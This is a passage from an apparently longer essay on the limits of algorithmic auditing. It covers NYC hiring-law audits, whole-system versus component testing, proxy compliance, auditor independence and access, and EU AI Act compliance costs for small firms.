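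These calculations leave out most of the deployment. The auditor does not have to check whether the scores predict who can do the job, so a tool that selected candidates at random would do very well. The audit also does not have to cover age or disability, where the applications came from, or what recruiters do with the scores. The UK regulator's audits of recruitment tools, by contrast, also looked at how suppliers collected and kept candidates' data.

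An average can also hide a problem at one employer. The city's rules allow several employers to rely on the same audit under certain conditions. Suppose a large employer's tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, while a small employer's tool selects 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.5 at the small employer, but it would be 0.95 in an audit of the combined data.

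In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents required by New York City's Local Law 144 and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without these documents is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers.

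Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because an employer with a worse result could stop using the tool or decide that the law did not cover it.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department handled complaints inconsistently, did little enforcement on its own initiative, and agreed to adopt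 most of the recommendations.

Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work well because applicants often don't know that an AI tool has screened them, according to the Comptroller's summary reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The department also had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing. An examiner could instead start from payments to software vendors, as they could when an inventory is incomplete.

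### Sound parts and a faulty whole

Suppose an auditor tests five parts of the lender's system separately and each handles 99 percent of applications correctly. If the faults occur independently, only about 95 percent of applications get through all five parts without an error, which leaves 147 a day with at least one. This calculation leaves out faults in the connections between the parts, which separate tests can't detect.

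In their August 2026 review, Davis and colleagues looked for audits that cover such connections. They started with 4,259 documents about AI audits and kept 58 that examine how parts of a system work together, how a system fits its surroundings, or how several AI systems interact. Among these, 65.5 percent propose or conceptualise an approach instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than 5 percent refer to an established standard or certification.

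The 58 documents cover 33 qualities, led by technical performance, which appears in 69 percent of them. Only three of the 33 are specific to integration:

- **Compatibility (10.3 percent):** whether the connected parts work together. At the lender, an auditor could check that a new version of the language model still returns income in the format that the scoring model expects.
- **Completeness (8.6 percent):** whether a process has everything it needs, such as a way to handle every type of payslip.
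- **Oversight (6.9 percent):** whether it is clear who has authority to decide, and whether those people use it.

Some auditors also present a test of the model as a test of the system. In an example from Davis and colleagues, auditors of skin cancer detection software claimed to cover whole systems but measured only the models' accuracy.

In a review by Rismani and colleagues, 57.3 percent of responsible-AI measures target the model and 3 percent target the full system. These figures don't show how much effort auditors put into each measure or how many faults each finds. One test that follows payslips from upload to letter could reveal more than ten accuracy statistics do. The review's search ended in November 2024, covered only documents in English and left out formal standards. It would also miss any integration tests that companies run but don't publish.

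Component tests are still useful for locating faults. A test of the whole system can show that it gets the wrong income for 60 applicants a day, but an engineer needs separate tests to find out whether the language model or the code after it is at fault. Davis and colleagues use the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, as their main example of the danger of neglecting the whole system. They attribute the crashes largely to an inadequately reviewed software change and to pilots' lack of training in handling the resulting errors.

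### Rewarding paperwork

Critics of AI auditing argue that it encourages companies to produce documents instead of safer products. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain how this could happen even if everyone behaves rationally.

In Burnat and Davidson's model, a supplier chooses how easy its product is to audit and how much to do to reduce harm. Customers buy only if the product reaches a minimum level of auditability, such as a required set of documents. The supplier does no more than this minimum because going further would cost money and make penalties more likely. How much it does to reduce harm depends on how likely it is that someone will be able to prove the harm. Customers who can't easily change supplier have less to gain from such proof, so they monitor less, which further weakens the supplier's incentive. Burnat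 and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance".

Their worked example is a product with a 60 percent chance of causing harm if the supplier does nothing. With most of the constants set to 1, the supplier reduces that chance by

*e* = 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*) / (1 + *m*) + Δ

up to a maximum of 0.6. Here *t* is the required auditability (0.2), *m* is the customer's monitoring, and Δ is the extra exposure to penalties that independent audits create.

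| Setting | Monitoring (*m*) | Reduction (*e*) | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing supplier is costly; no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Changing supplier is easier; no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Changing supplier is easier; independent audit (Δ = 1) | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

The supplier meets the documentation requirement in all three settings, so a customer who checked only the documents could not tell which setting applied. With these numbers, the independent audit would remove all the harm even if changing supplier remained costly. But Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers to illustrate how the incentives work, not to estimate what an audit would achieve. The result also depends on their assumption that a supplier can eliminate harm completely if it does enough.

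There is a little evidence about what clients want from audits. For the master's thesis *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, Sewandono (2023) interviewed AI auditors at one Dutch accountancy firm, who reported that clients mainly sought assurance to manage their reputation and their relations with stakeholders. A client with that motive may be satisfied with a certificate whether or not anyone tested the system. Green's objection to human oversight, that a visible safeguard can legitimise a flawed system, also applies to audits.

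Documents still matter. The Dutch passport agency could not check its own software because no contract included the necessary terms. The criticism is most convincing against examiners who only read documents. If the lender measures misread payslips as well as getting a certificate from its supplier, the supplier has a reason to improve its accuracy as well as its paperwork.

### Access and fees

Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that organisations pay for most outside audits of their own algorithms. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

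The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, with one in which auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors rechecked some of the new auditors' readings. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fees alone. Smoke is also easier to measure than unfairness in lending.

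Auditors need access as well as independence. Davis and colleagues describe an ethics audit of the drug company AstraZeneca. Outside partners had supplied some of the data and models, which limited what both the company and its auditors could examine. Auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics examined only one product, partly because their access was limited. Even the Dutch Court of Audit, which charges no fees, found that bodies with outsourced algorithms could not supply enough evidence about their suppliers' controls.

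Companies often object that wider access would expose trade secrets. Davis and colleagues reply that other industries give auditors access despite the same concern. They cite a medical-device programme in which a single audit serves regulators in several countries, who have full access to the audited systems. AI auditors could work under similar confidentiality rules, but a customer can't grant access to a supplier's system unless its contract with the supplier allows it.

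### The cost for small firms

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average high-risk system worth 170,000 euros. Verification could add 3,000 to 7,500 euros, bringing the total to between 5 and 9 percent of the system's value. The Commission also estimated that human oversight would cost each user 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year, which is less than the salary of one of the lender's six reviewers. But much of that salary may not count as a cost of the Act, since a lender might need people to check refusals anyway.

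These figures are for the original proposal, which legislators later changed considerably. They also leave out the largest expense for a company starting from nothing, which is a quality management system. A study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that a new system would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up and about 71,400 euros a year to maintain. For a firm that brings in 2 million euros a year, the setup cost equals 10 to 17 percent of annual revenue. The expense would be negligible for a large bank, which can meet most of the requirement through its existing governance. Burnat and Davidson cite an argument that compliance costs can therefore strengthen companies that already dominate a market.

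The Act's lighter rules on quality management and documentation for small providers reduce their burden somewhat. A small firm that buys a finished system also avoids most of a provider's duties. But a wrong refusal harms a loan applicant just as much when the lender is small, so lighter paperwork is easier to justify than lighter testing.

Some of the most useful tests take little time. Rereading the 149 payslips needed to detect a 2 percent error rate takes one person about five hours, at two minutes each. A small lender could do that every month and would learn something about its own applicants that it couldn't learn from its supplier's certificate.
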